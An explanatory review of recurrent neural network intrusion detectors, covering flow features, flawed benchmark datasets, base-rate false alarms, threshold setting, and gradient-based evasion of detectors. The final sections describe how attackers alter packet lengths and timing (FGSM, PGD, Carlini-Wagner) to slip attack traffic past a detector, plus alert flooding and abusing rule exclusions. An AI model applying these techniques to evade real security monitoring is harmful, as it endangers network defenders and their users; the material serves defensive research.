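# Adversarial robustness and uncertainty estimation in recurrent intrusion detection

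## What a recurrent intrusion detector reads and computes

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic at a point in a network and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack. The oldest systems compare traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Some newer systems learn from labelled examples to tell harmless traffic from hostile traffic. These include recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory from each step to the next. These systems are often used to detect botnets, which are groups of infected devices that an attacker controls remotely.

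A defender needs more than accuracy on ordinary traffic. Adversarial robustness is how well a detector keeps working when someone alters the traffic or tampers with the training data to make it fail. Uncertainty estimation gives each verdict a score for how much to trust it. Researchers combine the two in the hope that tampered inputs will receive high uncertainty scores.

### Packets, flows and what encryption leaves visible

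Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet contains a payload, which is its content, preceded by headers that give the sender's and receiver's IP addresses, the protocol, and the port numbers, which identify the sending and receiving programs. Packets in TCP, the protocol used for much web and mail traffic, also carry flags: SYN opens a connection, ACK acknowledges data, FIN marks the end of the sender's data, and RST aborts the connection. A flow is a sequence of packets that share a protocol, IP addresses and ports, treated as one communication.

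Detectors used to search the payload for harmful content. Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019) explain in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* that encryption has made this much harder, and attention has shifted to the packet sizes, timing, flags and port numbers that remain visible. Privacy rules and the volume of traffic also favor this shift, according to El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. Many networks therefore keep only a compact record of each flow, in standard formats such as NetFlow and IPFIX.

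The sizes and timing of messages can reveal an attack even when their contents are encrypted. A program that guesses passwords over an encrypted login service repeats nearly the same short exchange many times, and the resulting pattern of sizes and pauses is easy to recognise.

Tools commonly turn a flow into numbers in one of two ways. They can compute summary features once the flow is over, such as total duration, number of packets sent, average gap between packets and longest packet, or they can keep the packets in order and describe each one separately. Hartl and colleagues use the second method, with fifteen numbers per packet: source port, destination port, protocol, packet length, time since the previous packet, direction, and nine TCP flags. Only the ports and protocol stay constant through a flow. Before training, they rescale every feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by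 its standard deviation, so that a port number in the tens of thousands does not outweigh a flag that is 0 or 1.

### One step of an LSTM, and the path to an alarm

The most used recurrent network is the LSTM, short for long short-term memory. Each layer keeps two lists of numbers between steps. The cell state, c, is the long-lived store. The hidden state, h, is the part of that store which the layer passes on to the next layer and to its own next step. When a new input x arrives, the layer combines it with the previous hidden state h′ and the previous cell state c′:

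```
f = σ(W₁x + U₁h′ + b₁)       forget gate
i = σ(W₂x + U₂h′ + b₂)       input gate
o = σ(W₃x + U₃h′ + b₃)       output gate
g = tanh(W₄x + U₄h′ + b₄)    candidate content
c = f ⊙ c′ + i ⊙ g           new cell state
h = o ⊙ tanh(c)              new hidden state
```

The W and U matrices and the b vectors are the weights that training adjusts. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A gate is thus a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale the entries of the list it multiplies.

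Suppose a unit has a cell state of 0.8 when a packet arrives, and its gates take the values f = 0.9, i = 0.2 and o = 0.7, with candidate content g = −0.5. The new cell state is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.62, and the new hidden state is 0.7 × tanh(0.62), or about 0.39. The unit keeps 90% of its previous cell state and adds a small contribution from the new packet. If the forget gate stayed at 0.9, about 12% of the original content would remain after twenty packets; at 0.99, about 82% would remain. Training sets the forget gate's values indirectly, through the weights, and they can differ for every packet.

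After the last layer, the network takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and adds a constant. The result is the logit z, which can be any number. The sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability of attack. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, −0.2 becomes 45%, and about 4.6 becomes 99%. Some detectors instead compute one logit for "benign" and one for "attack" and apply a softmax, which gives the same probability as applying the sigmoid to the attack logit minus the benign logit. The detector raises an alarm when p exceeds the alarm threshold. This calculation does not guarantee that 99 out of 100 flows scored at 99% are attacks.

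### Judging a flow before it ends

The detector of Hartl and colleagues stacks three LSTM layers of 512 units each and has roughly 5.3 million weights with fifteen inputs. They did not tune this size closely because they expected any large enough network to do about as well. The network makes a new prediction after every packet, so it can raise an alarm while the attack is still running, whereas a detector built on whole-flow summaries has to wait until the flow ends.

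They trained and tested the detector on two public collections of staged traffic, CIC-IDS-2017 and UNSW-NB15, each with more than two million flows, using two thirds of the data for training. The table compares their results with earlier results from an ordinary feed-forward network, which has no memory. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

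| Dataset | Detector and unit scored | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017 | LSTM, per packet | 99.1% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | LSTM, per flow | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Feed-forward network | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | LSTM, per packet | 99.5% | 83.4% | 87.6% | 85.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | LSTM, per flow | 98.3% | 78.6% | 72.6% | 75.5% |
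| UNSW-NB15 | Feed-forward network | 98.9% | 84.5% | 82.9% | 83.7% |

Accuracy makes the detector look better than it is on UNSW-NB15, where only about 3.6% of the flows are attacks. A program that never raised an alarm would be right 96.4% of the time. The LSTM is 98.3% accurate but still misses more than one attack flow in four. The published figures are consistent, since that share of attacks, with the stated precision and recall, gives an accuracy of 98.3%.

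The feed-forward network is slightly more accurate than the recurrent one on CIC-IDS-2017 and clearly more accurate on UNSW-NB15. The recurrent network's advantage is that it can detect attacks early. Hartl and colleagues plotted its confidence after each packet on CIC-IDS-2017. Confidence was modest for the first couple of packets, then rose close to 1 for most attack types and stayed there. An attacker can also use this pattern to identify which packets are worth altering.

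### Three arrangements under one name

"Recurrent" describes a detector's network, but the input to that network differs widely between papers. In Hartl and colleagues' design, the network processes one packet at each step, and its memory spans a flow.

Other researchers make each step a whole flow, so the memory spans a window of successive flows. El Mahdaouy and colleagues are interested in this arrangement because many attacks look innocent one flow at a time. An infected machine that calls its controller every few minutes produces a series of small, ordinary connections, and only the repetition reveals the infection. They report that LSTMs have improved the detection of such attacks in studies that respected time order. A bidirectional LSTM, for example, breaks this condition because it also reads the sequence backwards. It judges each flow using later ones, so it works only on recorded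 traffic.

Some detectors give the LSTM one row of summary features as a single step. In the equations above, h′ and c′ are zero at the first step, so every U term vanishes and the forget gate has no effect. The output is then h = o ⊙ tanh(i ⊙ g), which depends only on the current row. This makes the LSTM a gated feed-forward layer. In a layer of 512 units, a little over a million recurrent weights have no effect on the output.

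A programmer can also feed the row to an LSTM one column at a time, so that 115 features become 115 steps. The LSTM can then carry information from step to step, but the steps follow the order of columns in the file, and no time passes between them.

*UNBUS* (Taheri, 2022), a study of botnet detection under attack, uses tabular data of this kind. The simpler of its two detectors passes its input through an embedding layer, which maps inputs to lists of numbers, then through a chain of ten LSTM cells and a two-way softmax. Dropout layers before and after the LSTM switch off half of their inputs at random during training. The other detector, a CNN-LSTM, adds a convolution in front, which slides a small filter along the input, and a pooling layer, which keeps the larger of each two neighbouring values. Taheri calls the layout one of many possible choices and did not try to find the best.

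The data come from two collections of traffic from Internet-connected devices such as cameras. Taheri took 108,623 samples with 115 features each from N-BaIoT, which covers nine devices infected with the Mirai and Bashlite botnets, and 311,913 samples with 10 features each from IoT-23, then used 70% of the samples from each collection for training.

| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
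|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT | LSTM | 98.56% | 99.69% | 98.78% | 99.23% |
| N-BaIoT | CNN-LSTM | 99.02% | 99.78% | 99.18% | 99.48% |
| IoT-23 | LSTM | 98.32% | 99.86% | 98.42% | 99.14% |
| IoT-23 | CNN-LSTM | 99.21% | 99.34% | 99.36% | 99.60% |

Taheri does not state how a row of features becomes time steps. Pooling over pairs needs at least two positions, which suggests that the CNN-LSTM reads the columns as a sequence. Either way, each sample is one row, so the network does not receive a sequence of packets or flows. El Mahdaouy and colleagues similarly class many published CNN-LSTM hybrids as effectively per-flow classifiers.

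The last F1 score in the table, 99.60%, is impossible because a harmonic mean cannot exceed both of the numbers it averages. The listed precision of 99.34% and recall of 99.36% give an F1 of 99.35%. The precision may be a misprint for 99.84%, which would give 99.60%.

A second and more important discrepancy is that Taheri describes both datasets as half benign and half botnet, but the reported results on N-BaIoT don't match a balanced test set. On a balanced set, the LSTM's precision and recall would give an accuracy of 99.2%, but Taheri reports 98.56%. The three figures are consistent only if about 94% of the test samples are botnet traffic, and the CNN-LSTM's figures on the same dataset imply the same share. With that share, a program that labelled every sample as botnet traffic would be about 94% accurate.

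### The datasets and their faults

All these numbers depend on a few public datasets, and researchers who examined the most popular one, CIC-IDS-2017, found many problems. It contains five working days of traffic from a small test network, with scripted users and fourteen kinds of staged attack. Its creators also supplied CICFlowMeter, the tool that grouped the packets into flows and computed about 80 features for each flow.

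Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, read the tool's source code and found that it closes a TCP flow at the first FIN flag, although a TCP connection ends only after both sides have sent one. The leftover packets, often just an ACK and a FIN, became separate flows with the same label as the original connection. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

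Some labels are also wrong. The dataset's makers labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during the attack period, whatever it contained. In the botnet traffic, the controller rejected two out of three connection attempts. Those attempts carried nothing malicious but were still labelled as botnet flows. More than a fifth of the dataset needed rebuilding or relabelling. These repairs reduced the botnet class from 1,956 flows to 738, and one class of web attack from 652 to 27.

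Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the data before and after repair. Overall accuracy was 0.99 both times and so did not reflect the rise in recall on botnet traffic from 0.45 to 0.99. On the faulty data, the model had learned to treat RST flags, which mark a refused connection, as a sign of a botnet.

*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports further flaws in the labels and packet capture. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the review to the dataset's 2018 successor in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, started from the improved release by Liu and colleagues and still had to remove 384,774 flows, or 18%, as exact duplicates or as identical rows with conflicting labels.

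Even a corrected dataset differs somewhat from what a working network would record. Standard flow meters cut a long flow after a set time even if packets keep coming, but CICFlowMeter does not, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). Comparing results is even harder because, according to *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022), research groups test on different interpretations of the same dataset, and some leave out whole classes.

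Relabelling cannot fix flaws in a dataset's design. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined the design of seven datasets. In CIC-IDS-2017, every denial-of-service attack, which floods or ties up a server until it stops responding, targets the same default web page. As a result, the server sends back almost exactly the same number of bytes in 97% of these flows, and that number never occurs in the benign traffic.

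They then took a published detector that reads ten features from each of the first ten packets of a flow, and replaced its hundred inputs with two size totals and the duration. A random forest using those three inputs did equally well. Experiments on traffic this uniform cannot show whether reading packets in sequence is worth the added complexity.

In UNSW-NB15, two features, the protocol and the time-to-live (a counter that limits how many routers a packet may cross), separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy, purely because of how the dataset's makers built the test network. Its attack classes also overlap heavily. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, adds that the documentation omits which attacks the makers ran and with what settings.

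Hartl and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving out time-to-live, which they suspected would mislead the detector. But they kept both port numbers, although Engelen and colleagues advise against using the source port and call the destination port debatable. When Hartl and colleagues trained a version of the detector that could cope with missing inputs, removing the destination port lowered accuracy on CIC-IDS-2017 by 2.5 percentage points, and removing the source port lowered it by 0.3. Removing any other single feature lowered it by no more than 0.1. Some of the detector's 99.7% accuracy therefore probably comes from learning patterns specific to the test network.

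The botnet collections have had less scrutiny. *Network Intrusion Datasets* classifies N-BaIoT as emulated traffic from a small network and lists no packet capture for it, so nobody can rebuild the packet sequences behind its 115 features. IoT-23 includes its packets. The original dataset has 23 features, while Taheri uses 10.

### Where recurrent detectors stand beside other designs

LSTM detectors date from about 2016, but signatures still dominate in practice. Feng and Sakurai (2025) conclude in *Network Intrusion Detection* that working systems make very limited use of neural detectors after more than twenty years of research. They mainly blame a lack of robustness, meaning both poor performance on unfamiliar networks and weakness against deliberate evasion. They say that large language models, the latest addition to the field, also face serious obstacles in deployment.

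Recurrent networks are no longer the obvious neural design for sequences. El Mahdaouy and colleagues note that they process steps one after another, which limits speed on a busy link, and that they lose information about events far back in a long sequence. Temporal convolutional networks, which slide filters over a fixed stretch of the past, run faster but can't use anything before that stretch. Transformers compare every step with every other, so they handle long gaps better, but their computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Graph networks represent which machines communicate with each other and can detect coordinated attacks that no single sequence reveals. A one-directional LSTM still has a practical advantage for live traffic because it needs to store only its current state for each flow.

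Zaro describes ensembles of decision trees as still the strongest and most widely used option for rows of summary features. Zaro tested several models on corrected CIC-IDS-2017, with alarm thresholds set to flag 1% of benign flows. Two tree ensembles detected practically 100% of known attacks, and a convolutional network and a transformer detected 99.9%. Zaro calls these figures a ceiling, because a random split puts flows from the same attack session into both the training and the test data. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of the traffic and tested on the latest 30%, the tree ensembles still detected 99.5% and 99.8%, but the convolutional network fell to 96.2%.

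Zaro did not test an LSTM, so the comparison is indirect. Still, there seems to be little reason to use an LSTM on single rows of features. The reasons to use recurrence are to raise the alarm before a flow ends or to detect patterns that span many flows.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Evasion means altering attack traffic so that an already trained detector classifies it as benign. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is usually slight. The attack must still work afterwards, which limits what the attacker can change. Attackers control what their own machines send and when, but not how the victim replies. Zaro uses this rule to count 42 of 82 flow features as alterable. Botnets are an exception because the attacker controls both ends of the connection.

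In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the training process, so the detector is faulty from the start. The attacker needs access to the training pipeline, whereas evasion requires only the ability to send traffic.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate which change to the input will lower the attack score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights, but can send trial inputs and see how the score changes, or train a substitute model and find inputs that fool it, which may also fool the detector.

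Hartl and colleagues study white-box evasion, while Taheri studies poisoning by an attacker who can interfere with the weight updates during training. Taheri calls the poisoned training samples "adversarial samples", the usual name for evasion inputs, so it is easy to assume that both studies examine the same kind of attack.

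## False alarms and the choice of alarm threshold

An attack evades detection when it scores below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold makes evasion harder but also flags more benign traffic. Benign traffic outnumbers attacks so heavily on a working network that even a tiny error rate on benign flows can produce enough false alarms to hide the real ones.

### The base-rate calculation

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector catches. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign samples that raise an alarm. Each rate is calculated from only one kind of traffic, so neither depends on how common attacks are. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, depends heavily on the proportion of attacks in the traffic.

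Take a network that carries 10 million flows a day, 1,000 of them malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of the malicious ones.

| FPR | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 990 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 990 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 990 | about 100 | 91% |

Detecting more attacks barely improves precision. At an FPR of 0.1%, catching every attack would add ten true alarms, and precision would still be only 9%. Zaro's detection rates are near-perfect, but the thresholds flag 1% of benign flows, which puts these results in the top row of the table.

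Axelsson (1999) applied this argument to the field in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and published a fuller version a year later as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging a positive test. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

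Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that logs a million records a day, grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events are intrusions. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real if every intrusion is detected, and 58% are real at a more realistic TPR of 70%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day. One person could perhaps investigate that many, but only 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that everyone would ignore them by then. Axelsson wanted an FPR below 1 in 100,000. Several detectors with published results at the time had FPRs 10 to 1,000 times higher than that.

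### How analysts cope

Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, so he used studies of power stations and paper mills. Researchers have since studied security operations centres, the teams that receive and investigate alarms.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts generated at a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The alerts came from fixed rules, not a neural network. The centre's nine-person team received about 134,000 alerts a day in the first part of the period and 25,000 in the second. In the second part, 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks, at least 27% from failed attempts, and 49% from benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate reason. Yang and colleagues could not explain the rest. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts in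 this second part, which left almost 14,000 a day.

Even the 0.01% figure slightly overstates the system's performance, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts it represents came from a single break-in through a misconfigured database. The first of those arrived two minutes after the attacker connected to the database, but nearly three and a half hours passed before an analyst cut off the server. Of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alerts, four were undetectable from network alerts.

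Studies disagree about how much false positives trouble analysts, and benign triggers, which are alarms set off by legitimate activity, may explain why. In an earlier interview study, analysts didn't see false positives as a major problem, but an analyst quoted in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) said that 99% of the alarms were false. After interviewing 21 practitioners at seven centres, Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these "false" alarms are benign triggers. One shop set off an alarm for database attacks whenever it sold a drop-leaf table, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Analysts may not blame the tool for such alarms, but they still have to check them. A benign trigger also counts as a false positive for a detector that sorts flows into benign and attack. Yang and colleagues know of no public benchmark that models benign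 triggers, so an FPR measured on staged traffic is probably too low.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) directly tested how false alarms affect people. Its "false alarm rate" is the share of alarms that are false (one minus precision), not the FPR. Volunteers, recruited partly from computer security courses, judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms; the other saw 7 true and 43 false. These mixes correspond roughly to the 0.01% and 0.1% rows of the table above.

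The second group took 40% longer, and its median precision in escalating alarms was 0.33, against 0.80 in the first group. Both groups recognised about 85% of the true alarms. The experimenters suggest that people who saw few real attacks escalated more false alarms to be safe, but most of the drop in precision seems to come from the smaller share of true alarms. The first group's medians imply that a typical participant escalated about 83% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones. Escalating at the same rates with 7 true and 43 false alarms would give a precision of about 0.40. Participants in the two groups made the right decision about equally often, on average 75% and 76% of the time.

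So the experiment doesn't show that false alarms make people much worse at judging each alarm, but it does show that reviewing them takes time. The second group spent 21 seconds per alarm, even though the alarms were simple and the group had a written guide. At that pace, the 11,000 daily alarms in the 0.1% row would take about 65 hours of work.

Professionals judging real alarms do somewhat better. In a 2026 field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, twelve employees of one operations centre made the correct decision in 83% of cases but could rarely justify it correctly. Software can sort, rank and group alarms before anyone reads them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats the objection that such tools work at the "end of pipe", handling a flood of alarms that better detection rules could have prevented.

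### Recovering the false-positive rate from published tables

Papers on intrusion detection often report accuracy, precision and recall but leave out the FPR. A little algebra recovers it. Let π be the share of samples that are attacks, R the recall and P the precision. As shares of all samples:

```
missed attacks = π(1 − R)
true alarms    = πR
all alarms     = πR/P
false alarms   = πR/P − πR = πR(1/P − 1)
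```

Missed attacks and false alarms are the only two kinds of error, so subtracting both from 1 gives the accuracy. Dividing the false alarms by the benign share gives the FPR:

```
accuracy = 1 − π[1 − R + R(1/P − 1)]
FPR      = πR(1/P − 1) / (1 − π)
```

Hartl and colleagues list the share of each attack type in their two datasets. The shares add up to 25.25% for CIC-IDS-2017 and 3.55% for UNSW-NB15. With the flow-level results of their LSTM, the formulas give:

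| Dataset | π | R | P | Accuracy, calculated | Accuracy, published | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 25.25% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 3.55% | 72.6% | 78.6% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0.7% |

Hartl and colleagues also report Youden's J, which is recall (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR). It is 99.0% on the first dataset and 71.9% on the second. Subtracting it from recall gives FPRs of 0.1% and 0.7%, which agrees with the first calculation.

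The CIC-IDS-2017 detector thus almost exactly matches the 0.1% row of the first table. Its published precision is 99.7% because a quarter of the flows in that dataset are attacks. On the imagined network, where one flow in 10,000 is an attack, its precision would be 9%. The UNSW-NB15 detector would raise about 70,000 false alarms a day, and only 1% of its alarms would be real.

Judging a flow before it ends adds to the difficulty. On CIC-IDS-2017, the per-packet FPR, calculated as recall minus Youden's J, is about 0.6%, six times the flow-level rate. If a defender raises the alarm at the first suspicious packet, each packet in a benign flow is another chance of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, a benign flow of ten packets would have about a 6% chance of raising one. The real figure should be lower, because the network carries its memory from packet to packet and the errors surely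 aren't independent. But the flow-level FPR still doesn't describe a detector used in this way. Axelsson had already noted that the unit of analysis needed more study.

A detector can have both high precision and a high FPR when attacks dominate the test set. Taheri's LSTM has a precision of 99.69% on N-BaIoT, but its figures imply that 94% of the traffic is botnet traffic, and at that share the formula gives an FPR of about 5%. On the imagined network, that rate would produce half a million false alarms a day.

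### Setting the threshold

These rates come from a threshold that was not chosen to limit false alarms. Hartl and colleagues separate benign flows from attacks at a logit of 0, or a score of 50%. A defender who needs to limit false alarms would instead fix a target FPR and then find the threshold that meets it. Given 500,000 benign flows and a target of 0.1%, the defender sorts the flows by score and puts the threshold just below the 500th highest.

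The measured performance of a detector depends on which flows the defender uses to set the threshold. In *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) studied detectors that examine files for malware, where false alarms must also be very rare. They found that other researchers usually set the threshold on the test set and then reported the TPR on the same files. The detector then meets its target FPR exactly, which a defender can't guarantee on future files. The sound procedure is to set the threshold on a separate validation set, apply it unchanged to the test set, and report the resulting FPR along with the TPR.

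In some cases, the two procedures gave TPRs that differed by more than 30% in relative terms. An error of that size could turn a TPR of 60% into 42% or 78%. The error generally grew as the target FPR fell, and also when Nguyen and colleagues used smaller validation sets. At a target of 0.001%, the threshold for 500,000 benign flows depends on the fifth-highest score, so a few unusual flows can move it a long way.

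Since a detector can now miss its target, Nguyen and colleagues propose a combined score that penalises any excess:

```
C = TPR − max(actual FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR
```

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and an actual FPR of 0.11%. If the target FPR was 0.1%, the excess is a tenth of the target and C = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the target was 0.01%, the excess is ten times the target and C = 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. Exceeding the target by a tenth lowers C as much as missing a tenth of all attacks, and this weighting is subjective. However, the score does penalize a detector that achieves a high TPR by exceeding the target FPR.

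Using a validation set reveals the error but doesn't remove it. Nguyen and colleagues aimed for nine tenths of each target FPR to leave a margin. Even so, an ensemble of decision trees with a target of 0.1% had an FPR of 0.149% on the test files. Its TPR was 53%, but exceeding the target reduced its combined score to 0.03. They also adjusted scores using each file's uncertainty, which brought modest improvements.

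They add that, for a reported FPR to be meaningful, the test set size multiplied by the target FPR should be at least about 100. This limits sampling error. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its square root, so an expected 100 false alarms will vary by about 10%, and an expected 5 by about 45%. Strictly, the test set size should include only benign samples, because only they can raise false alarms.

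The test portion of CIC-IDS-2017 in Hartl and colleagues' split has roughly 500,000 benign flows. That is enough to measure an FPR of 0.1%, which would produce 500 expected false alarms, but an FPR of 0.001% would produce only 5, too few to estimate the rate reliably. Confirming the FPR that the imagined network needs would take 10 million benign flows, or a full day of its traffic. In practice it would take even more flows, because those from the same session resemble each other.

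Nguyen and colleagues' own most demanding test does not meet the rule. They set a target false positive rate (FPR) of 0.001% on 4.2 million test files, which is 42 files. They report an FPR of 0.0004% for their ensemble of neural networks, or 12 of the 2.8 million benign files.

### The bind

A defender who has chosen a threshold this carefully has little room to change it when attackers start altering their traffic. The scores below are invented, except for 45%, which is the score Hartl and colleagues' simulated attacker aims for.

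| Flow | Score | Alarm at threshold 90% | Alarm at threshold 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing, unaltered | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| Password guessing, with longer packets and pauses | 45% | No | Yes |
| Benign: nightly backup to a new server | 70% | No | Yes |
| Benign: program retrying a failed login | 42% | No | Yes |
| Benign: ordinary web visit | 2% | No | No |

With the threshold at 90%, the defender misses the altered attack. Lowering it to 40% catches the attack but also flags the backup and the retrying program. If one benign flow in 1,000 scores between 40% and 90%, the change adds 10,000 false alarms a day on the imagined network. The attacker can then alter the traffic a little more, until it scores 35%.

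Raising the alarm threshold to keep false alarms rare also makes evasion easier. An unaltered attack that the detector scores at 99% has a logit of about 4.6. The attacker must lower the logit to 0 to get below a threshold of 50%, but only to 2.2 to get below a threshold of 90%, which is about half the reduction. Robustness tests that use a threshold of 50% therefore overstate how well the same detector resists evasion once its owner raises the threshold.

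Moving the threshold only trades missed attacks for false alarms, or the reverse. To reduce both, a defender needs a detector that scores altered attacks higher than benign traffic, or another signal that separates the two. Adversarial training is meant to produce such a detector, but it can also increase false alarms.

### When the attacker wants false alarms

Some attackers would rather raise alarms than avoid them. Axelsson recalls old advice that burglars should break in during normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms will be slower to react to a real one.

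Deliberately flooding an intrusion detector with false alarms became notorious in March 2001, when the FBI warned about a program named Stick. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) explains that Stick read the public signatures of a popular detection system and sent packets that matched them. The resulting flood could fill the detector's storage, overload its alert channel, or leave analysts unable to find the real attack among the fakes. None of the fake attacks needed to work. Against a learned detector, the equivalent would be traffic that is easy to generate and scores above the threshold.

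Tedesco and Aickelin address alert floods by limiting each type of alert to two per second after an initial burst of 20 and counting the rest. On a recorded flood, this reduced 300,741 alerts to 696. A limit can also discard the one alert that matters, so they group alerts by the step of a known attack plan they belong to and limit each group separately, which protects only against plans the defender has already mapped.

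A patient attacker could benefit from the way defenders respond to false alarms. The owner of a learned detector may raise the threshold, while the owner of a rule-based system adds an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a shared collection of rules for searching computer logs. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. An attacker without special privileges can satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that depend on a program's file path just by choosing the right filename.

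## Evading the detector with altered traffic

To stay below the alarm threshold, an attacker has to change the detector's input values without breaking the attack. There is less room to do this with traffic than with an image, because an image has thousands of pixels that can each change slightly, while a packet has a handful of features, and most of them must keep their values for the connection to work.

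### What the attacker can change

Of the fifteen numbers that the LSTM of Hartl and colleagues reads for each packet, their simulated attacker changes two: the packet length and the gap since the previous packet. It leaves the TCP flags alone, because a wrong flag can violate the protocol and make the communication fail. Three rules limit the changes:

- The attacker can alter only packets that its own machines send, which in botnet and backdoor traffic means both directions.
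- A packet may grow but not shrink, since a smaller packet would carry less information.
- A gap may grow but not shrink. Some gaps could safely be shorter, but others are already as short as the network's physical speed allows. Telling them apart is complicated, so Hartl and colleagues forbid all shortening.

In a password-guessing attack, for example, the attacker can pad each guess and wait longer before the next one, but the server's replies stay as they are.

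Real attackers can often choose their source port, which the detector also reads, and can sometimes send a packet earlier, but the rules allow neither change. The rules do allow padding the first packet of a TCP connection, although that packet normally has no payload, so a real attacker would have little in it to pad.

### Searching for a disguise

A white-box attacker can compute a gradient, which shows how much a small increase in each input would raise or lower the score. A recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step, so the attacker first unfolds it into a chain with one copy of the network per step, then works backwards through the chain. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this method on an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Changing about 9 words in an average review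 of 71 made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews, even though it had been trained on them. Packets are easier to alter in one way, because the gap between two packets can grow by a millisecond, and words can't be changed by such small amounts.

Hartl and colleagues tried three search methods. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

```
X̃ = X + ε · sign(∇L(X))
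```

X is the original flow, X̃ is the altered one, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's verdict is. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so every feature moves by the same amount, ε. Suppose that lengthening a packet by one unit lowers the logit by 3, while lengthening the gap by one unit raises it by 1. With ε = 0.5, FGSM would lengthen the packet and shorten the gap, lowering the logit by about 2. The attacker isn't allowed to shorten the gap, so the logit falls by only 1.5.

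Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step gives a feature a value that breaks a constraint, PGD replaces it with the nearest permitted value. This version also limits the largest change to any single feature, known as the L∞ distance.

The Carlini-Wagner method looks for a small change that is just large enough. It minimises

```
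d(X, X̃) + κ · max(Z(X̃), δ)
```

where d is the distance between the two flows, Z is the logit, and κ sets how much evasion matters compared with staying close to the original. Hartl and colleagues measure distance by adding up the sizes of all the changes (the L₁ distance), and use projection to enforce the rules.

While the logit is above δ, the second term pushes it down. Once the logit falls below δ, the maximum is the constant δ, so only the distance still affects the search, which then moves the flow back towards its original form until the logit is close to δ again.

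The usual choice, δ = 0, would leave the flow at a score of 50%, on the decision boundary. Small random delays in the network between attacker and victim could then push the score back above 50%. Hartl and colleagues therefore chose δ = −0.2, a score of 45%, but did not measure how much delay this margin allows for. The margin of 0.2 also assumes an alarm threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 90% (a logit of 2.2), the same flow would have a margin of 2.4.

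### Which attacks can be disguised

Carlini-Wagner worked best and FGSM worst, although FGSM was the fastest. For a fair comparison, Hartl and colleagues gave FGSM and PGD the same average L∞ distance that Carlini-Wagner had used. Loosening PGD's distance limit barely helped. They see this as support for earlier advice to lower the logit directly instead of raising the loss. Raising Carlini-Wagner's κ disguised more flows but required larger changes and slowed the search. They could disguise about 80% of attack samples with changes they considered acceptable.

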